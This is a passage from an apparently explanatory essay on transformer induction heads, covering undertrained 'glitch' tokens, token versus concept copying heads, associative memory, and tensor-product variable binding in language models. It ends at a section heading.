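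The tokens whose unembedding vectors are closest to B's had an induction strength roughly halfway between B's own and that of random tokens. A compressed copy of B should leak to similar tokens in this way. However, induction strength fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour and only slightly from the first neighbour to the fifteenth. Compressed copying alone would produce a smoother decline, so something else in the model seems to identify B exactly.

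The experiment covers one small model and measures the whole model's output, so it can't show which head causes the spread. The first 10,000 tokens also probably leave out the rarest ones, because standard tokenizers number tokens roughly in the order they create them, starting with the most common fragments.

Work on larger models has sampled from the whole vocabulary but averaged the results. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) fed Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL repeated sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random. He shrank the vector of one token by a few percent and measured how much the vectors at later positions changed. In all three models the response peaked 63 places later, at the token before the repeat of the altered one, where a model doing induction would use the altered token to make a prediction. But each average came from 32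 sequences, or 2,048 draws, which is less than 1% of Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. If one token in two hundred failed completely, the average would barely change. To find such tokens, researchers have had to search the vocabulary itself.

### How a vocabulary comes to hold tokens the model never learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, using a different, smaller collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets its own token even if it is very rare in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be.

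The merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a 2026 model from Alibaba, "rastructure" is a token because it was an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it for ordinary text, so the fragment rarely appears alone.

Land and Bartolo's counts for models that share a tokenizer show how much the training text matters. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, a large text collection, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 undertrained tokens in the model. They confirmed 14 in Pythia 6.7B, which has the same tokenizer and training data, but 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the tokenizer but was trained on other text. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made the phenomenon famous, fails in GPT-J and Phi-2 but isn't among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, whose tokenizer both models use.

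To find such tokens without access to the training text, Land and Bartolo examined the models' weights. Many models use separate matrices for reading tokens in and for predicting them. If a token never appears in the input, its input vector is changed only by weight decay, a routine shrinking of weights, so it drifts towards zero or stays near its small starting value. Every training step also lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer, so the output vectors of tokens that are never right end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore ranked tokens by the length of the input vector or, where the model uses one matrix for both jobs, by closeness to the average output vector of known unused tokens. For OLMo, whose training counts are public, both indicators tracked how often tokens occurred in training, from never to extremely often.

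They then tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious, using prompts that make a model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191, most of which were among the 2% that had looked most suspicious.

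### What happens when a model has to repeat them

When asked to repeat the string "Mediabestanden", Llama2-7b-chat answered "hello world". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome" and got a reply about curry. When they put a space before "Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into ordinary tokens and the model correctly described the games studio. Across seven models with three tokenizers, the researchers found 7,895 of 182,517 tokens on which a model failed to repeat the string, spell it or give its length.

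In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the same three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models, including several from 2026. The table gives their counts for seven of the models. The first two count columns cover only repetition, the task closest to what an induction head does.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Share | Failed any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
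| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% | 11.9% |

These shares are far above those found by Land and Bartolo, who confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues' figure for its close successor is 9.1%. Most of the gap probably comes from the criteria. Tang and colleagues took the model's most probable output at each step and required an exact match, so a token fails if the model prefers the same word without its leading space. A token with a probability of 30% can fail that test, though it easily passes Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues also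 included fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out. Their count therefore covers all tokens that the model doesn't reproduce exactly on request, while Land and Bartolo counted only those it can scarcely produce at all. Neither figure measures how often models fail on ordinary text, where these tokens hardly occur.

No comparable rates exist for the closed models of the past two years, but Tang and colleagues cite online reports of similar problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

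### Instruction, vector or circuit

A failure to repeat a token can have at least three causes, only one of which would be a defect in the copying circuit. One cause is that the model may not do what the prompt asks. Land and Bartolo mention models so biased towards English that they translate a foreign word when asked to repeat it. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by supplying the model's answer up to the point where the string should appear, and by counting a token only if it failed under three different prompts. Even so, across ten models, its search found an average of about 980 failing tokens per model in the first 2,000 it tried.

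Their prompt happens to be a clean test of induction. The same opening mark appears before the string in the request and again at the end of the prepared answer. The mark is A and the string under test is B, so the model can solve the task by attending to whatever followed the earlier mark. Such tests only measure copying. They don't test whether an undertrained token can serve as A, the token that triggers the match, because an ordinary mark fills that role.

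Tang and colleagues supply the best evidence that most of these failures are not failures to follow the instruction. They left each model frozen and replaced a failing token with a series of ordinary tokens that spell exactly the same text, so only the input vectors changed. When they searched for the best spelling of each token, this repaired 82% of the repetition failures on average, and between 76% and 90% in each model. It would not have helped if the models had misunderstood the instruction. Splitting a token into the two pieces it was merged from, without a search, repaired only about 38% to 44% of failures on the combined test in the three models where they tried it. Some of those pieces may themselves be undertrained.

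The toy circuit of the previous section shows how a working head can fail when a token's vector is poor. There, a match between A and A scored 5, and the head put 97% of its attention on B. The score multiplies A's vector by itself, once through the query and once through the key, so it grows with the square of the vector's length. If A's vector were a tenth as long, the score would be 0.05 and B's position would get 21% of the attention, barely more than the 20% it would get if attention were spread equally. Real transformers rescale vectors before each layer, which reduces the effect, but rescaling can't add identifying information that the vector lacks. The same problem seems to have affected OpenAI's models before GPT-4o. Given strings of this kind, they produced something else, and Land and Bartolo found that the models then could not tell their wrong version from the original.

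Copying B also depends on its output vector. Land and Bartolo suggest that models learn a constant signal that gives very negative logits to tokens that are never the right prediction. An induction head could then attend to the correct position and copy the token, but the signal could still keep the token's logit too low for the model to produce it. Jamba's training data contains the start-of-text marker, yet the model's highest probability of producing it was about one in a hundred million. The marker is always given and never has to be predicted, so its input vector can be well trained while its output vector keeps the model from producing it.

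Evidence about the circuit itself comes from rare tokens whose vectors did get some training. In the copying task of *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), a model sees A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C, and has to produce D. The tokens are arbitrary, so their meaning doesn't help, but copying still gets worse when they are rare. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether rare tokens go through a different circuit. They divided the vocabulary of five Pythia models into four bands by how often each token occurs in The Pile. For each band, and for a mixed control, they ran an automated search that removes connections between components one by one and keeps those that the copying needs. Three runs per condition for each model gave 75 circuits.

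The circuits looked different from band to band, and those for low-frequency tokens were larger. But connections the search found for only one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Activations from one band could also stand in for those from another. To check that the method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and the method found two mechanisms in these models.

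Their test could miss accuracy differences smaller than one to three percentage points, and it did not cover features inside a component. It also concerns rare tokens more than untrained ones, since Pythia has very few untrained tokens. Within those limits, rare and common tokens appear to share a copying mechanism that works less well on rare ones. This fits *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which disabled heads in larger models and found that one group of token-copying heads is important for copying both English words and randomly sampled tokens.

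### A general rule with bad inputs, or a mapping that fades

These results can be read as showing that the head's rule is general and that the failures come from defective embeddings of some tokens. Similarly, a program that multiplies price by quantity is still general if one memory cell loses its contents. In the toy example, shrinking A's vector left the head's two tables unchanged, and they still treat all tokens alike. The model as a whole fails the renaming test, however, because swapping A with a token whose vector is intact changes the model's predictions.

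On the other reading, the head learned a mapping that works for the kinds of vector common in training and weakens as vectors become less like those. "Copy any token" would then describe the head's behaviour only on familiar kinds of vector. Restricting the rule to "all properly trained tokens" would not solve the problem, because the boundary of that domain is just where the mapping stops working. Marcus's rule for verb stems also has a restricted domain, but whether something is a verb stem doesn't depend on how well the rule handles it.

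Bad inputs explain the complete failures well, but not the spread in the two-layer model, where thousands of presumably ordinary tokens differed greatly in how strongly the model copied them. The narrowness of the heads is a better candidate for explaining that spread, although nobody has yet shown how it would produce an equal spread for A and B.

Plotting copying accuracy against how often each token occurred in training would help to separate the two readings. If the rule is general, accuracy should be flat for tokens with adequately trained vectors and drop steeply below some small count. If the mapping fades as tokens become rarer, accuracy should decline across the whole range. Pythia and OLMo are suitable because their training counts are available. The plot should treat a token's role as A separately from its role as B, and it should record both the attention to the right position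 and the final probability, to distinguish a failed match from a suppressed output.

A steady rise in copying accuracy with token frequency doesn't show whether the heads have learned a general copying rule, because token vectors also improve gradually with training. A better test is to keep the heads fixed and give an undertrained token new input and output vectors, similar in length and general character to trained ones. If the heads apply a general rule, they should copy the token immediately. If copying is still weak, the heads depended on something particular to the vectors they were trained with.

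*Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes a related experiment in which the change was made during training. Under ordinary training, its models learned to use the context for arbitrary tokens but later lost that ability. When the researchers reset all the token vectors to new random values every fixed number of steps, the models kept it. Resetting for only part of the training also restored performance on rare, undertrained and entirely unseen tokens. Their explanation is that resetting makes unfamiliar vectors a normal kind of input. The lexinvariant models of Huang and colleagues, which got new random vectors with every sequence, support the same conclusion. A transformer can therefore learn to copy tokens whose vectors it has never seen, but ordinary training rarely requires this, since nearly every token it has to predict is one it has seen many times.

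## Copying the token or copying its meaning

When a familiar word repeats in a text, a model can copy it in two ways. It can copy the word's tokens one at a time, which works for any string, or it can copy the word's meaning and generate the tokens from that. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* presents evidence that language models do both, mostly with different heads. Only token copying could pass the renaming test, because a consistent renaming turns a word like "windowpane", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", into three unrelated tokens that mean nothing together.

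### Finding the heads that carry whole words

The researchers searched four models for such heads: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their method relies on words that the tokenizer splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies single tokens helps the model produce only "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later, so the researchers measured each head's effect on this "next-next" token.

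They used activation patching, in which an experimenter records a component's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another.

1. The clean prompt consists of random tokens, a multi-token name, a line break, the same random tokens again, and the first token of the name. The model should continue with the name's second token.
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so all it contains of the name is that final first token.
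3. At the last random token, just before the name's first token, the researchers replace one head's output with its output from the clean prompt.
4. They record how much this raises the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$.

A head's concept copying score is the average rise over a set C of 1,024 names, such as "Paul Chambers":

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P_{\text{patched with } h}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big)$$

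The name's first token is in both prompts, so a head can't raise its score by promoting that token alone. The token copying score uses the same procedure, but with random tokens instead of names and the next token instead of the next-next one. The researchers drew the random tokens from shuffled documents to avoid undertrained tokens, so their results provide little evidence about undertrained ones.

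The two rankings picked out mostly different heads. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token of a random string, but the largest of these effects was at most a third of the largest effect for names. So the concept heads are probably not just copying several tokens at once.

Single heads have tiny effects, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and every other head in that model had an effect less than roughly a tenth as large.

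The attention patterns fit the same division. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied, and its concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece of the word. Earlier work had found that models tend to store the meaning of a split word at its last piece. Across the model's heads, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last piece. Some heads attended to both.

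### Removing one route at a time

Disabling many heads together provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that repeated the words, translated them into English, or gave a synonym or antonym for each. The model had to supply the tenth item of the second list. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The researchers disabled the top-ranked heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages over 1,024 unrelated documents.

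In Llama-2-7b, disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense strings but did not impair translation or the production of synonyms and antonyms. Disabling concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words with either set of heads disabled, which makes sense if the other set can do it alone.

The models also paraphrased where they would normally have copied. With its top 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and "many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". But only Llama-3-8b produced code that did the same thing as the original, and Pythia-6.9b didn't preserve the meaning of the text until the researchers reduced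 the number of disabled heads to 16.

The separation is less clean in the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also damaged copying of nonsense, and in Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also damaged translation. The researchers are not sure why this happened in Pythia, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in that model, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. In Llama-2-7b, the separation was also weaker for words that fit in a single token, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

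Another experiment shows that the concept heads carry a word's meaning. The researchers recorded the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b translated "niño" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of about 80 heads worked best. The output language seems to depend on function vector heads, which carry information about the task. Patching those heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one switched the output to English and kept the word's meaning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identifies function vector heads as the main drivers of learning from a few examples.

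A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), used the weights of each group of heads to filter word vectors, then did arithmetic on the results. For example, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "Japan" should give a vector near "Tokyo". The concept filter made this arithmetic more accurate for capital cities and for family words that differ in gender. The token filter did better on changes of spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly".

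The concept heads may still follow a rule. "Copy the next word, whichever word it is" applies only to words, as Marcus's rule applies only to verb stems. But a string counts as a word here only if the model learned a meaning for it in training, and the rule fails the renaming test over the full vocabulary. Token heads remain the better candidates for content-independence, but they may not have it, because they too must tell tokens apart to find their target.

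### Searching by content without depending on it

An induction head finds B by matching tokens, so it resembles a content-addressable memory, which finds items by their content. A critic could object that this kind of search does not access a variable.

The contrast behind this objection comes from the psychologists Gallistel and King (2009), who argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* that brains must contain an addressable read/write memory. In an ordinary computer, a variable is a named location, and the program fetches its contents in the same way whatever the value. According to Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, such a memory must store each item separately under an address, return it unaltered, and not be content-addressable. An associative memory instead strengthens links between items, so that presenting one item calls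 up those linked to it. Gallistel and King held that neural networks lack an addressable memory. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a hostile review, quotes the passage as an example of their cavalier attitude to neuroscience.

The argument was about the brain, but it carries over readily to transformers. On this view, an induction head has a cue, A, and something associated with it, B, but no location called "the token that came next". A different cue leads the search to a different place.

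In one respect the resemblance to an associative memory is exact. Nagle and colleagues describe the correlation matrix memory, a grid of cells that stores an input and an output pattern by incrementing every cell where both are active. Without the softmax, the weighted sum that an attention head computes would be

$$r_i = \sum_j (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big)\, q_i$$

The bracketed matrix is a memory of this type, which stores all the key–value pairs in the text on top of one another. Nagle and colleagues note that such a memory recalls orthogonal patterns perfectly and blends those that are not orthogonal. They used one to model how scrub jays choose which trays to search for hidden food, and they consider the blending useful because real cues are imprecise. The softmax in a transformer reduces the blending but does not eliminate it.

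The reply to the objection is that an operation can read contents without depending on which contents they are. A program that checks whether x equals y reads both values, but its result depends only on whether they are the same. Sameness is the only relation between two tokens that could work like this. Renaming can turn any identical pair of tokens into any other identical pair, and any different pair into any other different pair, so a matching score that no renaming can change takes only two values, one for "same" and one for "different". An induction head with such a score, like the one in the toy circuit, is content-independent even though it searches by content.

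The separation between what the circuit matches and what it returns also matters. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, compares a gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a cell reads the gene, to the address of a memory register. The promoter gives access to the information in the coding part. But proteins find a promoter by recognising its sequence, so the machinery must match this address by content. An induction circuit has the same division, with A in the key acting as the address of B in the value.

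In *The physical basis of memory* (2021), Gallistel objects that an association doesn't specify any relation. He points out that if two people's initials are merely associated in someone's mind, nothing follows about whether the two were married or own a carwash together. The previous-token head avoids this problem, since what it writes always means "this token came just before".

Lookup can use both content and address. In GPT-2, an earlier head finds a position by matching tokens, and the pointer heads use that position. The remaining difference from a computer's memory is that its addresses are unique, while a text may contain A many times with a different token after each. The head then has to return a blend of those tokens or use more than A to choose among them.

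So the objection is wrong that searching by content always rules out access to a variable. But the reply applies only to a head that tests whether two tokens are the same, and trained heads often respond to tokens that are similar.

### When a similar token counts as a match

Olsson and colleagues proposed that in larger models induction heads also complete patterns of the form A* B* … A → B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. If A* and B* are words in one language and A and B are their translations, such a head can help translate a sentence word by word. The heads in their examples also copied random tokens, so a single head can do both.

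One of these heads, in layer 26 of a 40-layer model, was tested on synthetic lines of text. Each line followed one of four templates, such as a month and an animal, and ended in a number that labelled the template. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to lines from the correct template.

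This behaviour is useful, but it fails the renaming test. Suppose the toy text reads D A* B C A, and A* is similar enough to A to score 4, where an exact match scores 5 and anything else scores 0. B's position then gets $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 93%, of the attention. If we replace A* with an unrelated token E throughout the text, the prediction of B should stay the same, since neither A nor B was renamed. But E scores 0 against A, so B's position gets only 20%, the same as every other position.

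The failure comes in degrees. As far as matching is concerned, a head passes for every renaming π that leaves its scores unchanged:

$$s(\pi(a), \pi(b)) = s(a, b) \quad \text{for all tokens } a, b$$

If s tests for sameness, every renaming qualifies. If s tests whether two tokens belong to the same class, a renaming that exchanges "January" with "April" qualifies, but one that exchanges "January" with "grey" doesn't. If s is a learned similarity with a slightly different value for each pair, hardly any renaming qualifies exactly. A head that matches tokens by class still follows a rule, with classes of token as its variables. It is hard to say what the variables would be for a head that uses a learned similarity.

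A defender of the rule could argue that the dependence lies outside the head. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a head may copy literally when it reads token information directly, and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. If those layers give an English word and its French translation nearly the same vector, the head might apply one test of sameness to both, and its variables would range over meanings. This resembles the argument that a good copying circuit can fail on a bad token vector.

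The defence works only to the extent that the vectors fall into clean groups. Dot products vary continuously, so "cat" would also match "dog" to some degree, and narrow heads have trouble keeping similar tokens apart even when they match exact tokens. The standard test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens, and it is poorly suited to detecting this confusion because random tokens seldom resemble one another.

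Recent models depend heavily on lookup by meaning. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes a way to find heads that retrieve information when a question shares no words with the relevant passage. Disabling these heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the score on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which tests reasoning over facts scattered through long documents, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Disabling random heads changed the scores by no more than 0.05. The retrieval heads may work differently from induction heads, so these figures don't measure approximate matching in induction heads.

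### Heads that also use the surrounding text

An exact match on A is often not enough. A text about California and Texas may contain both "San Francisco" and "San Antonio", and a head that looks only for earlier occurrences of "San" will attend to both cities.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times and looked at which repetitions its induction heads attended to. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to that repetition.

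Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They drew eight tokens at random, fixed four orders for them, and repeated each order eight times, arranging the repeats randomly into a 256-token sequence. A token can have a different successor in each order, so a head must use what came before that token to predict the next one. In a harder version, the orders formed larger repeating groups.

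All three Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to the successor from the correct order, while those in earlier layers did not. Disabling all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and removed much of the largest model's accuracy. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

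Saanum and colleagues also disabled one head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that always attends one token back. An induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the present one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the correct order. On the simple two-head account, removing a previous-token head should have stopped the matching, so presumably other heads still supplied the previous token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that several such heads in a chain can pass information forward from further back, which would explain how the induction head recognises a longer context.

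This sensitivity to context, like matching on two tokens in a row, doesn't by itself make the heads fail the renaming test, because the correct next token in the synthetic sequences depends only on the order of arbitrary tokens. Saanum and colleagues emphasise that the heads respond to structure in tokens that never occur together in ordinary text.

The researchers also tested 16 natural-language sentences, each presented in two orders, and showed that adaptive induction heads attend more to the correct continuation of an ambiguous phrase. One prompt mentions the French Quarter in New Orleans and a landmark in New York, then a love of southern cuisine, before the final "New". No token match links southern cuisine to New Orleans, so the model must instead use what it learned in training. A renaming that replaced "southern" with another word would remove the link.

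Another prompt falls in between. It says that planet Fulty has less sunlight than planet Julty and that the speaker likes the sun, then stops before naming the planet the speaker likes going to. The names are invented, so swapping them should swap the answer. Replacing "less" with "more" should also change the answer, from Julty to Fulty. If the head's attention follows the correct answer in all these versions, the head generalizes over the planets' names but depends on the word that compares them.

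## The previous-token signal as a binding of filler to role

The previous-token head leaves a signal at B's position that in effect means "the token before this one was A". The signal combines a filler, A, with a role, "the token before this one". It is a binding if the model combines the two by one operation that works for any filler. If the model instead stores a separate item for each token, unrelated to the others, the induction head is only reading entries from a long list.

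### The binding problem and the tensor product

A network that handles structured input has to represent which items are present and also which place each one occupies. Adding up the items' vectors loses the places, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a general solution. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in one by each number in the other, and the network represents the whole structure as the sum

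$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

For example, let A be (1, 2) and B be (3, 1). Let the role "current token" be (1, 1) and the role "previous token" be (1, −1). At B's position in the text "A B", the representation is

$$B \otimes r_{cur} + A \otimes r_{prev} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

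Unbinding, Smolensky's term for recovering a filler, multiplies this matrix by the role vector and divides by 2, the role vector's squared length. The "previous token" vector gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1)/2 = (1, 2), which is A, and the "current token" vector gives (4 + 2, 3 − 1)/2 = (3, 1), which is B.

In the text "B A" the fillers trade roles, and the matrix at the second position becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

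Plain addition would have given (4, 3) in both cases. Unbinding is this simple because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If they were only linearly independent, a slightly different multiplication would still recover each filler exactly, but if they were identical, there would be no way to separate A from B.

### The head's output as a tensor product

A trained transformer doesn't compute tensor products at B's position. A previous-token head that puts all its attention one place back adds a fixed linear map of A's embedding to B's:

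$$h = e_B + M e_A, \qquad M = W_O W_V$$

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use a layer of just this kind as an example of what they call additive matrix binding. It is a compressed tensor product. Take (1, 0) as the vector for "current token" and (0, 1) for "previous token". The tensor products then amount to writing $e_B$ and $e_A$ one after the other, in a list of 2d numbers if each embedding has d. Now let W be the matrix [I | M], with the identity on the left and M on the right. Then

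$$W(e_B \otimes r_{cur} + e_A \otimes r_{prev}) = e_B + M e_A = h$$

In GPT-2 small, W compresses 1,536 numbers into the 768 of the residual stream. The equivalence also holds in the other direction, because for a fixed role, any linear map applied to f ⊗ r is a linear map of f. Each role therefore corresponds to a matrix that acts on its filler.

M can serve as the role because its output always lies in one subspace of the residual stream, with at most 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. A later head that reads only from that subspace picks up A and largely ignores B, as long as B's own embedding has only a small component there. Wattenberg and Viégas show that this nearly holds if M is a random rotation. Real heads fit this description less well because their matrices have low rank, the network rescales vectors between layers, and M may be close to the identity.

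If M is the identity, the query A in the toy text D A B C A matches every position where A is either the current or the previous token. Positions 2, 3 and 5 each get about a third of the attention, and two of those three hold A. The induction circuit uses M to solve this small binding problem.

M also has to be reusable, because a head has too few parameters for a lookup table. Storing an unrelated 768-number vector for each of 50,000 tokens in the role of previous token would take 38.4 million numbers, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ of one GPT-2 small head have 98,304 in total. The previous-token head therefore does well on the requirement that the binding operation be reusable.

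But any attention head that moves information by a fixed linear map satisfies this algebra, including heads that nobody would describe as handling variables. It matters more whether later heads use the output as a binding, by reading from the right subspace and undoing M.

### What the induction head reads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested this. They first trained a two-layer model, with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, to continue repeated segments. Partway through training, the model began to copy segments longer than its training examples and drawn from a different token distribution. At the same moment, the subspace that the first head wrote to became closely aligned with the subspace that the second head read from. The product $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ of the two heads' matrices also developed large diagonal entries.

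Unbinding would produce this diagonal. If $W_{QK} M$ is roughly a multiple of the identity, the induction head's score for a query token q against a previous token A is roughly a multiple of $e_q \cdot e_A$. The induction head has then undone the first head's map and compared the filler with the present token. When fewer than about 740 different segments were used as the repeated ones in training, the same model failed to learn this rule within 20,000 steps, and if the pool was small enough it memorised the segments.

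Song and colleagues then studied pretrained models, including GPT-2 and several with 7 billion parameters or more. They identified previous-token heads and induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, and found the same alignment between many pairs of them. They then used two interventions to test whether the heads share a single format.

In the first experiment, they shuffled the $W_{QK}$ matrices among the induction heads, so that each head did its matching with another's weights. The models' probability of predicting the right token fell only mildly. It fell a great deal when those matrices were replaced with ones from other heads chosen at random. Shuffling the $W_{OV}$ matrices among previous-token heads gave the same pattern. Many heads seem to write "the previous token was A" in nearly the same way, and many others seem able to read it. This is closer to a common role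 than the algebra for a single pair of heads requires.

In the second intervention, Song and colleagues stacked the $W_{QK}$ matrices of the induction heads and took the directions that these read most strongly, which they called the bridge subspace. It had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth as many as the residual stream in the other models. They then edited the keys of a quarter of all the models' attention heads. Copying accuracy fell heavily when the edit removed the bridge subspace from the keys, but only a little when it removed everything else.

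The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bridge subspace is by construction what induction heads mostly read, so removing it should disable them whichever heads write to it. The other half of the test is more informative, since it suggests that about 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions carry nearly everything the model needs for the match. The evidence that previous-token heads write to those dimensions comes from the alignment of the weights and from the shuffling.

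Song and colleagues also tested unusual fillers. They gave models sentences with arbitrary symbols in place of people's names, and lists of examples with symbols in place of category labels. Removing 50 induction heads sharply reduced accuracy on these tasks but barely reduced it on the ordinary versions.

### Labels that do not carry the filler

The previous-token head copies A itself to B's position. A model could instead mark A and B with a matching label that contains neither. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such labels and call them binding IDs. In one task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to name Bob's city. On their account, the model adds one vector to the activations for "Alice" and a partner vector to those for "France", and another pair to "Bob" and "Thailand".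 To answer, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

They tested this on LLaMA-30b by estimating the difference between the first and second labels and using it to swap the labels on the two countries. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

| What the experimenters swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
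| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The labels also worked across tasks. On a version with three people, where random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, compared with 0.88 for labels from the same task.

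As bindings, these labels are more abstract than the previous-token signal. The label for the first pair is the same whoever is in it, and it can join items that are far apart. But a label records only that two things go together, whereas M also records how they are related. The labels aren't perfectly discrete either, since models confuse two that lie close together. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model doesn't use them.

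Later work reduces their importance further. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that retrieving an item by its place in the order works well for the first and last pairs but becomes unreliable in the middle of a longer list. Models then also rely on two other mechanisms. One, called lexical, finds an item through its partner, so "pie" leads to "Ann" in a text where Ann loves pie. This is close to what an induction circuit does with A and B.

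A model trained on small programs combines both kinds of information at one position. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, a 12-layer transformer read 17-line programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, then gave the value of one variable. The answer could be up to four assignments away, and the programs included other chains as distractors. The model first learned only that answers are numbers (12% accuracy), then to guess from the first lines of the program (56%), and finally to follow the chains (over 99.9%). It kept the first-line shortcut for programs where that works.

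At the token to the right of each equals sign, the trained model's residual stream held the number in one small subspace and the name of the variable on the left in another. When the researchers swapped only the number subspace with that of a different program, the model's answer changed as expected in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for the name subspace. The name appears two tokens earlier, so the copy of it held here is much like a previous-token signal, with a role ("the variable this line defines") that depends on the line's format. One head worked on both the second and the third step of a chain, which suggests that the model represents the steps similarly.

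### Tensor products in seven language models

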